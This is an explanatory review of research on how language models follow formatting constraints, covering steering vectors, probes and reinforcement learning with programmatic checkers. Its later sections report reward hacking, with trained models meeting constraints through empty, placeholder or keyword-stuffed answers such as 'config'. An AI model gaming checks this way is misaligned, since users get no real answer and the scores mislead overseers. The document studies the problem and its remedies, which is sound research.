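If compliance is one ability that models have learned imperfectly, varied training should improve it on all constraints, and a change that helps with one constraint should usually help with others. If it is several skills, gains on a new constraint should depend on which skills it requires, and the same change could help with some constraints while harming compliance with others.

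In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval's prompts with written reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. Reasoning lowered prompt-level accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed the result for 10–20% of prompts, some for better and some for worse. Accuracy on constraints that involve planning, such as counting across the whole response, rose by 5.3 points on average, while accuracy on those that depend on exact details, where one stray character means failure, fell by 8.5.

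Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a difference between the groups was guaranteed. Applying the same groups to four models from another family, Hunyuan, was a better test. In all four, reasoning improved planning by 11 to 20 points and reduced precision by 5 to 10. Longer answers explain much of the loss in precision, since they give a model more chances to make a mistake. Among Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss was only about two points.

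*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) added the same IFEval-style constraints to prompts with and without an assigned role. The role mainly interfered with constraints that competed with writing in character, and didn't cause a general collapse in formatting. Differences between models also vary by constraint type. Goldstein and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on constraints about code snippets, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83, although scores were close on most other types.

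All this favours the view that instruction-following is a bundle of separate skills, but that alone doesn't easily explain why Tülu improved on every type of IFBench constraint, or why training with six constraints helped on prompts with one or two. The most plausible reading is a mixture. Models may share a general tendency to notice and prioritise constraints, but need a separate skill to carry out each one. Training could strengthen the tendency quickly, which would help wherever the model already had the skill, but a stronger tendency couldn't make a model able to spell or write Yoruba.

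Senthil Kumar's analysis of the models' reasoning fits this account. For planning constraints, the relevance of the reasoning to the constraint had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the answer met it. Some failed answers followed highly relevant reasoning, so the models had apparently identified the constraint but couldn't meet it.

A sharper test would remove a whole skill from training, such as every constraint that involves counting, and then measure compliance with only those constraints. A general tendency to comply should produce some gain, while a set of purely separate skills should produce almost none. Even a gain wouldn't show whether one mechanism in the network handles all constraints, since several mechanisms could improve together.

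## Whether models represent a constraint apart from the request

A program that checks for commas treats a poem and a cover letter the same way. A model may also apply "use no commas" to any text as a single general rule, or it may work out what the rule means separately for each request. If constraints are modular for the model as well as for the checker, the same constraint should have a similar representation inside the network whatever the request.

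Researchers can look for such a trace directly. They can also copy the trace into a model whose prompt doesn't contain the constraint and check whether the output still meets it.

### From paired prompts to a steering vector

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. They encode the results of the network's computation so far, and the next layer builds on them. Such a list is a vector, which has a direction and a length. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations while the model generates text, to change its output without changing the prompt or the weights.

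Stolfo and colleagues, who take the narrow view of instructions, computed steering vectors for IFEval's format constraints in four small models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2). They used these steps:

1. Write a request in two versions, one plain ("List some facts about Lionel Messi") and one that also asks for valid JSON.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt, in one layer.
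3. Subtract the plain version's activations from the other version's.
4. Do the same for many requests and average the differences.
5. Scale the average to a length of 1, so that only its direction is left.

Let *h*ᵢ be the activations for plain request *i*, *h*ᵢ⁺ the activations with the constraint added, and *N* the number of pairs. The direction *u* is then:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ)

*u* = *d* / ‖*d*‖

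Here ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. The averaging relies on modularity. Averaging over many requests should largely cancel out anything specific to Messi and keep whatever the constraint adds every time. If the constraint had a different effect with each request, the average would be mostly noise.

To steer a new request with activations *h*′, the researchers add *w* × *u*, where the weight *w* is:

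*w* = *z* − *h*′ · *u*, with *z* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ · *u*)

The product *h*′ · *u* measures how far the activations already extend in direction *u*, and *z* is how far they extend on average when the prompt contains the constraint. The weight is *z* − *h*′ · *u*, the amount needed to bring the activations to that average.

An invented example with two numbers instead of thousands shows the arithmetic:

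| Request | Plain | With the constraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (2, 6) | (2, 4) |
| B | (2, −1) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Average | | | (3, 4) |

The average difference has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). With the constraint, A's component along *u* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6 and B's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, so *z* is 6. Suppose a new plain request has activations of (2, 1), whose component along *u* is only 2. The weight is then 4, and the steered activations are (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2), whose component along *u* is 6. Steering changes nothing at right angles to *u*, so if the model represented the topic of the request there, that information would stay the same, at least in this layer.

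Stolfo and colleagues made this change in a single layer, at every token. They chose the layer by testing on separate prompts and excluded layers where steering produced degenerate output. If no layer improved compliance with a constraint, they did not steer for that constraint.

### Similar traces for many constraints

Stolfo and colleagues compared Phi-3's activations for different prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Activations for different requests were clearly more similar when the requests shared an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks than when they had no constraint. The effect was stronger for an instruction to answer in Urdu. Activations for two unrelated requests with that instruction were more similar than activations for the same request with and without it.

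This is what one would expect if the model represented constraints separately from requests, but the similarity may partly reflect the coming output rather than a stored instruction. The model prepares its first word at the last token of the prompt, and any answer in Urdu starts with an Urdu word.

The differences for individual pairs of prompts also fell into well-separated clusters for comma bans, lowercase, JSON, titles and quotation marks, regardless of the request, but they were scattered for required closing phrases and for answers limited to "yes", "no" or "maybe".

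The researchers then checked which tokens each vector makes more likely. These included brackets and "json" for the JSON vector, common German words such as "die" for the German one, "Islam" and "Pakistan" for the Urdu one, and "India" for the Hindi one. The Urdu and Hindi vectors seem to carry associations with places and religion as well as a language, which complicates the claim that a language constraint leaves the content alone. However, this doesn't show that the steered answers were about Pakistan.

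### What steering changed

When the prompt left out the constraint, models met format constraints by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. Writing the constraint in the prompt instead of steering raised it to between 60% and 90%. Steering worked better for letter case, where Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma complied more often with steering alone than with the written instruction alone. When the prompt did contain the constraint, steering still noticeably raised compliance in two of the four models.

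For length, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from phrases such as "The answer should be brief" and set the weight by hand. These are Phi-3's responses to one request for a film plot:

| Weight | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The same vector, at a weight of 20, also improved compliance with written limits of one to five sentences. The phrases used to compute it contained no numbers, so it can't have specified the limit. It made responses shorter in general, so more of them fell within the limits.

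Steering for two constraints at once, such as lowercase and a banned word, improved compliance with both. Vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the base models, and in the smaller base model they worked better than vectors from that model itself. A base model must therefore already be able to act on these directions, and instruction tuning may mostly make them easier to find and use.

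Steering lowered response quality slightly, about as much as writing the constraint in the prompt did. A few responses were worse; for example, when steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 wrote a story that repeated the same sentences. In another steered response, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original 13 colonies. That mistake isn't in the part of its unsteered answer that the paper prints, which suggests that steering towards a format can also introduce factual errors.

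### Where the vectors failed

Stolfo and colleagues first built the vectors for banned words in the usual way, from prompts with and without an instruction to avoid a word. In the most revealing failure, many of these vectors made the banned word more likely. The vector for avoiding "fish" raised the probability of "fish", "Fish" and "marine". For a few words, such as "hypothesis", the vector instead raised the probability of the word "instead", which is closer to the intended effect.

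They got much better results by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. With only a written ban on "step", Phi-3 ended a software guide with "By following these steps", but with steering it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". This method still needs a separate vector for each word. At least in these experiments, the model doesn't seem to have a general representation of "avoid" that could be combined with any word. The clearest representation was of the word itself, which fits the finding in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that a model's tendency to use a word largely remains after the word is banned.

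Steering also worked poorly for required closing phrases, such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" The required phrase can vary between prompts, and the averaged vector mixes them all, so it probably contains none of them clearly.

JSON and titles failed in a different way. Both had well-separated clusters in Phi-3, but steering with the vectors didn't improve compliance at any layer when the prompt didn't mention the constraint. For titles, steering sometimes made models repeat the opening bracket. A distinct representation is apparently not enough to produce the behaviour. The researchers left five of the 12 format constraints other than language unsteered in Phi-3 because no layer improved compliance, which also helps explain why the average stopped at about 30%.

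### A harder test of the same idea

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested whether directions learned from prompts with a constraint would work on new questions without it. They used 1,014 questions to find the directions and set aside another 1,014 for testing. The five constraints were: use only lowercase, write one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!" Responses had to pass a programmatic check, and an LLM judge also assessed whether they were coherent and addressed the question.

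| Model | No constraint given | Best internal method | Written constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

More elaborate ways of finding a direction hardly improved on the simplest, an averaged difference like the one above, which came within two points of the best method in every model. All the methods did best on lowercase. None ever produced the closing sentence "Hope this helps!" in any model, although the written instruction worked well.

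That result casts doubt on the explanation for the earlier failure with closing phrases, because here the phrase never changed and averaging couldn't have blurred it. The problem is more likely timing. A constant push can make a model write every word in lowercase, but to end with a certain sentence, the model has to answer normally and then produce three particular words in order.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a method that can vary the push from token to token. The main model receives only the request. A small added network reads the constraint, together with the main model's current activations and its 16 most recent steered ones, and calculates a new change for each token. Its training target combines the main model's own predictions with and without the constraint:

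target ∝ (probability without)^(1 − *α*) × (probability with)^*α*

The number *α* sets how strongly the constraint applies. Suppose "The" has a probability of 80% and "the" 20% without an instruction to write in lowercase, and these probabilities are reversed with the instruction. At *α* = 1, the target is the prediction with the instruction. At *α* = 0.5, the two words are equally likely, and at *α* = 2, "the" rises to about 98%.

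On IFEval, the method did much better than a fixed vector would lead one to expect. These are prompt-level strict accuracies for three of the six models, with the best value of *α* in each case:

| Model | No constraint given | Steering only | Written constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6% | 53.8% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 47.5% | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.0% | 43.3% | 61.7% | 68.2% |

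The model receives the constraint and the request by separate routes here, and still combines them about half the time. But the training data covered all 25 of IFEval's constraint types and included 376 of its requests, though not the matching constraint texts. The added network also receives the main model's activations, which contain information about the request, so it may have learned how to apply each constraint to a given kind of text. This makes the result weaker evidence for modularity than a fixed vector that works on new requests.

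### One direction or many

A single direction may combine several things. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025; a different He from the AdvancedIF author) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as French words.

They ran 800 inputs with and without an instruction, in six wordings and several languages, and picked the features that most reliably activated when the instruction was present. They varied the wording partly because they had found that a vector built from a single wording barely worked when they rephrased the instruction. This suggests that such a vector reflects the instruction's wording as much as the constraint.

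Steering with a single feature never worked, even when the feature was clearly about translation into French. Steering with 15 features worked best, with the model fully following the French instruction about 25% of the time, and adding more features made the results worse. Sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features, so this result doesn't show that an instruction has 15 parts. Some of the 15 features also had no obvious connection with French.

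GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs, and its looser grade included responses that mentioned the instruction without following it. When one model was steered to include the keyword "Sunday", it wrote "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information," which a keyword checker would pass. Most of the instructions also asked for a translation or a summary, which are requests, not constraints, on the narrow view. The study is better evidence about how models represent tasks than about modular constraints.

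### Digests formed before the question

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, also studied short tasks, but they separated giving the right kind of answer from giving the correct one. Their "instructional accuracy" measures only the first. If the instruction is to state an animal's usual colour, "green" for a flamingo would count, but "yes" would not. Most models they tested scored above 50% on this measure for most tasks.

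They then looked for the point at which the OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, register what to do. Each prompt gave an instruction first and a query, such as an adjective, second. Different instructions applied to the same queries, so "comparative" and "antonym" required different answers for the same word. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run the full prompt and record the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction.
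2. Run the query alone, with a meaningless filler token in front of it.
3. Replace the filler's activations with the recorded ones, and see whether the right answer moves up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

The right answer moved up, so the recorded activations contained a usable summary of the instruction. A language model processes text from left to right, so the summary contained nothing about a query that came later. The order of the prompt guarantees that part of the separation. The result is informative because the model could apply the summary to whatever query followed.

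The first sentence of one instruction asked whether an animal can fly, and the second required a "yes" or "no" answer. In the 1-billion-parameter models, more of the strong paths to the answer started at the end of the first sentence than at the end of the second. The models seem to have summarized the request before they read the constraint. This is only one instruction, but it is unusually relevant to whether models represent the request and the constraint separately.

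Replacing the activations in two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of replacing each separately. A method that changes only one layer, as Stolfo and colleagues did, could therefore miss a constraint that the model represents. These experiments also tracked the right answer rather than the right kind of answer, so the internal results don't separate following the instruction from knowing the fact.

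Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the task from the model's activations. It was right more than 98% of the time across 200 rewordings of each instruction, even in base models. An earlier paper, *Do LLMs internally "know" when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024), examines whether a single dimension that yields instruction-following can be isolated.

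High probe scores are less impressive than they look. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank competing instructions, points out that if a model produces two different outcomes, it must encode the difference somewhere. The paper recommends comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only surface features of the prompt, rather than with chance. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features alone would have given 0.80. Rewordings of "state its antonym" probably share words such as "opposite", so the 98% might also look less striking against such a baseline.

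### What changes when training improves compliance

Training can also help show which parts of a network matter for constraints. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six models with up to 14 billion parameters on 7,906 prompts, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each constraint met. Compliance rose substantially, including on other benchmarks, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed level or improved.

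They then measured how much each part of the network had changed. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, which let each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and these changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers. In the four examples they show, words that stated a constraint, such as "5 words", influenced the output more after training. Irrelevant words influenced it less, and the words at the core of the question influenced it about as much as before.

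This fits the idea that training mainly teaches a model to notice constraints. That ability may also be partly separate from knowledge, because earlier research cited by Bigoulaeva and colleagues located factual associations in the network's feed-forward modules. But a large change isn't necessarily an important one, and a few examples can't show how typical the pattern is. A better test would be to undo only the attention changes and check whether compliance falls back.

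### What successful steering can show

For letter case and brevity, a direction calculated from some requests changes how a model answers others. This would be hard to explain if the model represented the constraint differently for each request. The model therefore represents these constraints separately from the request, at least to the extent that part of the representation is common to many requests and later layers act on it.

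If a model represented a constraint entirely apart from the request, steering the constraint would also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Cai and colleagues tested this for the length of a model's reasoning on math problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering method that shortened the reasoning most cut it by 22.8%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A written request for brevity cut it by 29.6%, but accuracy fell only to 47.2%. Steering toward brevity apparently affected something the model needed to solve the problems. In Qwen3-8B, steering did not cause a comparable drop in accuracy, but it barely shortened the reasoning.

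Steering is weaker evidence about how models normally comply, because it can produce compliance through a mechanism they don't normally use. This is clearest with banned words. Models often obey a written ban, yet the steering vector derived from such bans can push them towards the forbidden word, so normal compliance must depend on something the vector leaves out.

The prompt itself is the most likely candidate. Attention can return to a written constraint at any token, for instance when the model might add "Hope this helps!", whereas a steering vector taken from a single position has to carry all the information at once. This would explain why written constraints work so much better than steering and why training changed the attention modules most, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

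A more direct test of normal compliance would leave the constraint in the prompt and remove the constraint's direction from the activations. If the model then stopped following the constraint but answered the question equally well, the direction would be part of how it usually complies. If it still complied, it would have to be using another mechanism.

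## What goes wrong when only the constraint is scored or rewarded

Compliance scores avoid arguments about facts and quality because the checker ignores the answer, but this also means a model can get a full score without answering anything. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon et al., October 2026) found that some leading models do much the same in practice.

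### Full marks without an answer

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and used the benchmark's own checkers to measure compliance. To measure quality, they had three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each response from 1 to 10 for how well it answered the request, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. They then averaged the judges' ratings.

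Models that complied more often with the constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. To test whether these models were simply worse at answering, the researchers also gave models the same requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that complied best.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation of a topic and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00. IFBench counts the second response as a success. An ordinary explanation can easily include five numbers, so the model could have met both the request and the constraint.

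Some loss of quality is unavoidable, though. If every third word has to be in French, a judge rating how well the response answers the original question may well mark it down, even though the user asked for the French. But Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench's prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, so a drop to 2.00 should rarely be necessary.

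Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, whose model comparisons are widely used, assesses instruction-following only by compliance on IFBench. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of 294 questions five times and reports prompt-level loose accuracy. Its IFBench leaderboard also lists each model's cost, speed and token use, but not answer quality.

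IFBench scores counted towards Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index from August 2025 to June 2026. The company then removed the benchmark from the index because it no longer separated the best models well enough, not because of concerns about quality (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company still publishes IFBench scores for new models.

### How training finds the shortcut

A weakness in a score does more damage when developers train a model on that score. The model can learn to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is called reward hacking. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A checker that only looks for the brackets will pass the response `<<title>>`, which copies the placeholder instead of giving a real title. The paper connects this with Goodhart's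 law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

IF-RLVR makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so the model can learn to cheat without intending to. Short or empty responses often have fewer ways to fail. A one-word response, for example, can't repeat a word too often, as a careful paragraph might. If the empty responses pass more often, training will favour them.

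Guo and colleagues measured reward hacking with trap prompts that invite shortcuts. They looked for four signs: copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers. They kept the trap prompts out of training, since a model rewarded for avoiding these signs might learn other shortcuts. A model trained with code checkers alone showed at least one sign on up to 66% of the trap prompts.

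### What IF-RLVR does to other abilities

Pyatkin and colleagues tested their IF-RLVR models on other benchmarks too, including AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares responses to ordinary requests.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | 15.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | 59.4 |
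| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 | 26.0 |

Tülu lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight. Tülu's scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning barely changed. The training evidently preserved most of the model's knowledge but made it worse at using that knowledge to write useful answers.

In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also required certain keywords, at least six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeatedly wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, without attempting the calculation.

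Qwen2.5-7B's low scores need a different explanation, and Pyatkin and colleagues attribute them to its being a base model with no post-training except IF-RLVR. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for solving a mathematics problem or writing a helpful reply. They don't report its scores before IF-RLVR, so we can't tell from the table whether the training also did harm. Its MMLU score suggests it still knew a good deal. Judged on IFEval alone, it would look better than Tülu did before IF-RLVR (87.8 against 81.1), although Tülu was far more useful.

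The same trade-off appears in a larger model. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with checkers as the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 84.0 to 89.4. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses to difficult prompts, its score fell from 71.0 to 63.8, and its score for creative writing fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Its average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning barely changed, from 56.41 to 56.74.

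Yoon and colleagues found signs of this in released models. They compared three OLMo 3 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. After that training, all three complied with constraints more but gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the checkers may not be the only cause.

### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checkers leave out. Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) be the probability of response *y* given request *x* and constraints *c*. Then:

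*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) + constant

*p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) is the probability that the response meets the constraints. If a program can determine whether it does, this probability is 1 or 0. *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely the response would be if the prompt contained only the request. IF-RLVR rewards the model for meeting the constraints, but its checkers don't measure *p*(*y* | *x*).

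Suppose a model has only four possible responses to a prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than ten words. The probabilities below are invented.

| Response | Probability given the request alone | Checker | Probability given the request and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about John Gamgee | 0.900 | fail | 0 |
| "John Gamgee" | 0.080 | pass | 0.80 |
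| "Thomas Edison" | 0.019 | pass | 0.19 |
| "Ice ice ice" | 0.001 | pass | 0.01 |

The three passing responses have a total probability of 0.1 given the request alone, so by Bayes' rule, dividing each response's probability by 0.1 gives the last column. "John Gamgee" is 80 times as likely as "Ice ice ice", but the checker gives them the same reward.

The model's knowledge affects the result only through *p*(*y* | *x*), which is why Gamgee ranks above Edison. But this term reflects what the model has learned, true or not, so a model that had learned that Edison built the rink would rank Edison first.

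### Rewarding likely answers

An obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every extra token, so Yoon and colleagues used the average log-likelihood per token:

*ℓ*(*y*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, and *π* is the probability the model assigned to each token before the new training. Qwen3-1.7B received a bonus that grew with this average, as long as the response met at least one constraint.

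The bonus replaced one kind of reward hacking with another, because the model learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another copy is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average. The typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%, and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly below the 2.16 from training with checkers alone.

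Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The researchers calculate how likely each would be given only the request. The response written under the constraints sets the lower limit, *ℓ*₀, and the unconstrained one sets the upper limit, *ℓ*₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

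| Average log-likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below *ℓ*₀ | Share of constraints met |
| From *ℓ*₀ to *ℓ*₁ | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if that share is above zero |
| Above *ℓ*₁ | 0 |

Suppose *ℓ*₀ is −1.5 and *ℓ*₁ is −0.8, and three responses meet every constraint. An empty response at −5 gets a reward of 1, a proper answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.3 gets 0. The bonus of 0.1 is small, but training compares responses to the same prompt, so it can determine which of several passing responses becomes more likely. But the empty response still gets a higher reward than a good answer that breaks every constraint.

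Both limits are necessary. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench:

| Training | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 |

Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard. Training of this kind often penalizes a model for moving too far from its original version, and they strengthened that penalty. This brought quality back to 3.98, but compliance was only 23.00, so almost all the benefit of the training was lost.

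They repeated the main comparison with four other setups, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. On average, checkers alone raised compliance from 26.98 to 44.93 and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised compliance to 34.64 and kept quality at 4.59.

One prompt asked what a piece of code did and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The original model gave a short explanation that met the limit and scored 7 for quality. After training with checkers alone, the model answered only "config", which also met the limit but scored 1. After training with CALIF, it gave a proper explanation and scored 7 again.

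Training with checkers alone lowered quality by 1.26 points on average even when both the original model's response and the trained model's response passed. When the training turned a fail into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points. The corresponding fall under CALIF was only 0.28 points.

CALIF also did better on tests with criteria about content. Yoon and colleagues compared the five models with their original versions on nine measures from three such benchmarks, including AdvancedIF and FollowBench. CALIF improved 40 of the 45 results, while checkers alone improved 14.

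### Rewarding a judge's opinion

Other remedies use a second model to assess the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people would prefer. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the preference model's score, the final reward *F* is:

- *F* = *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *F* = *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *F* = *V* if *V* ≤ 0

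Suppose a prompt has one constraint and the checker gives a reward of 1 for meeting it. The total reward is then 2 for a good response that complies, 0.5 for a poor one that complies, and 0 for one that breaks the constraint. Tülu trained with this reward scored 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval.

Guo and colleagues are stricter. They reward a response only if it meets every constraint and an LLM judge decides that it does what the user wanted. A bare `<<title>>` should earn nothing. They report that adding the judge cut the rate of hacking on their trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. Their method also raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.64 to 83.73 without lowering its average on general benchmarks. Without the judge, a model reached 90.0% on IFEval but had a high rate of hacking, so the higher score was misleading.

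Zhang and colleagues reward the model for meeting written criteria about the content of each answer. They found that vague requests lead to vague criteria, so they rewrite each request as a specific scenario. They then compare a stronger model's answer with one from the model in training and turn the differences into criteria. An LLM judge decides whether each new response meets the criteria.

The improvement depended on rewriting the requests. Using criteria with the original requests lowered the Arena-Hard score from 71.0 to 68.6, while using them with the rewritten requests raised it to 76.5.

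The table compares three of the remedies with training on checkers alone:

| Remedy | Measure | Before | Checkers only | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| | AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| CALIF | IFBench compliance | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| | Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Criteria for each request | IFEval | 84.0 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
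| | Arena-Hard | 71.0 | 63.8 | 76.5 |

The three studies used different models and training data, so the table can't show which remedy is best. But all three remedies recovered most or all of the lost quality and gave up much of the gain in compliance. The preference reward kept about 45% of the gain on IFEval but only about a quarter on IFBench, whose constraints are less familiar (the score rose from 25.5 to 30, rather than to 44.6). CALIF kept about 43% of the gain on IFBench. The criteria left the IFEval score slightly lower than before training.

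Giving up some compliance is not entirely a loss, because responses such as "config" contributed to the higher scores. None of the studies reports how much of the gain came from such responses.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a judge's bonus on the same models. For Tülu 3, a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge led to compliance of 26.89 and quality of 5.43, compared with 29.78 and 5.23 for CALIF. The judge had a slight advantage on quality because the researchers used the same grading instructions for the bonus and the final test. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs no judge and at most one extra pass through the original model for each response.

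Judges and reward models also create shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a preference reward alone, its responses grew so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' limits, and its Arena-Hard score dropped to 25.8. A length penalty brought the score back to 71.4, but the model's creative writing performance remained well below its starting level.

### Coherence as a condition for credit

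Changing the scoring rule can deal with the worst responses without a full rating of quality. The Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 2*, describes such a rule for an Arabic version of IFEval. It distinguishes explicit instructions, such as a word limit, from implicit ones, such as replying in the language of the prompt and making sense. A response in the wrong language, an incoherent one or one with excessive repetition scores zero, whatever explicit constraints it meets. In the notation used for checkers:

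score(*c*, *y*) = coherent(*y*) × *v*(*c*, *y*)

Here coherent(*y*) is 1 if the response meets the implicit requirements and 0 otherwise. The original IFEval code already fails empty responses, and this rule does the same for text that is almost as useless. It would presumably give no credit for the flower-shop response stuffed with keywords.

Applying the rule takes hardly any knowledge of the subject, so it keeps most of the narrow score's appeal. "Thomas Edison" is a coherent reply to the ice-rink question and would still get full marks for meeting a word limit. But a fluent paragraph on the wrong topic might also pass, depending on how strictly the scorer requires a response to fit its context. Coherence is also harder to judge than word count, and scorers could reasonably disagree about a one-word answer such as "config".

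The Jais Team uses this rule for evaluation, not as a training reward. As a reward, it would discourage gibberish but might still encourage the shortest response that makes sense.

### The case for the narrow score

The checker's verdicts are still correct. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" does include exactly five numbers, and a measure of compliance should record that. The mistake is to treat the score as a measure of how well a model handles the whole prompt.

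Keeping the scores separate also made the problem visible. If Yoon and colleagues had used only a joint score, they would have counted the DeepSeek response as a failure and couldn't have told it apart from a good explanation with six numbers in it.

The defence works only if evaluators also report the quality of the same responses. For example, the near-perfect IFEval scores of very small models such as LFM3-1.7B don't show how often the models also answered the request. An LLM judge could rate the quality of those responses separately, so any errors it made wouldn't affect the compliance score.

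The defence is much weaker for training. An evaluator can publish two numbers and let readers weigh them, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. If that reward doesn't measure the quality of the answer, the answer can get worse without lowering the reward.
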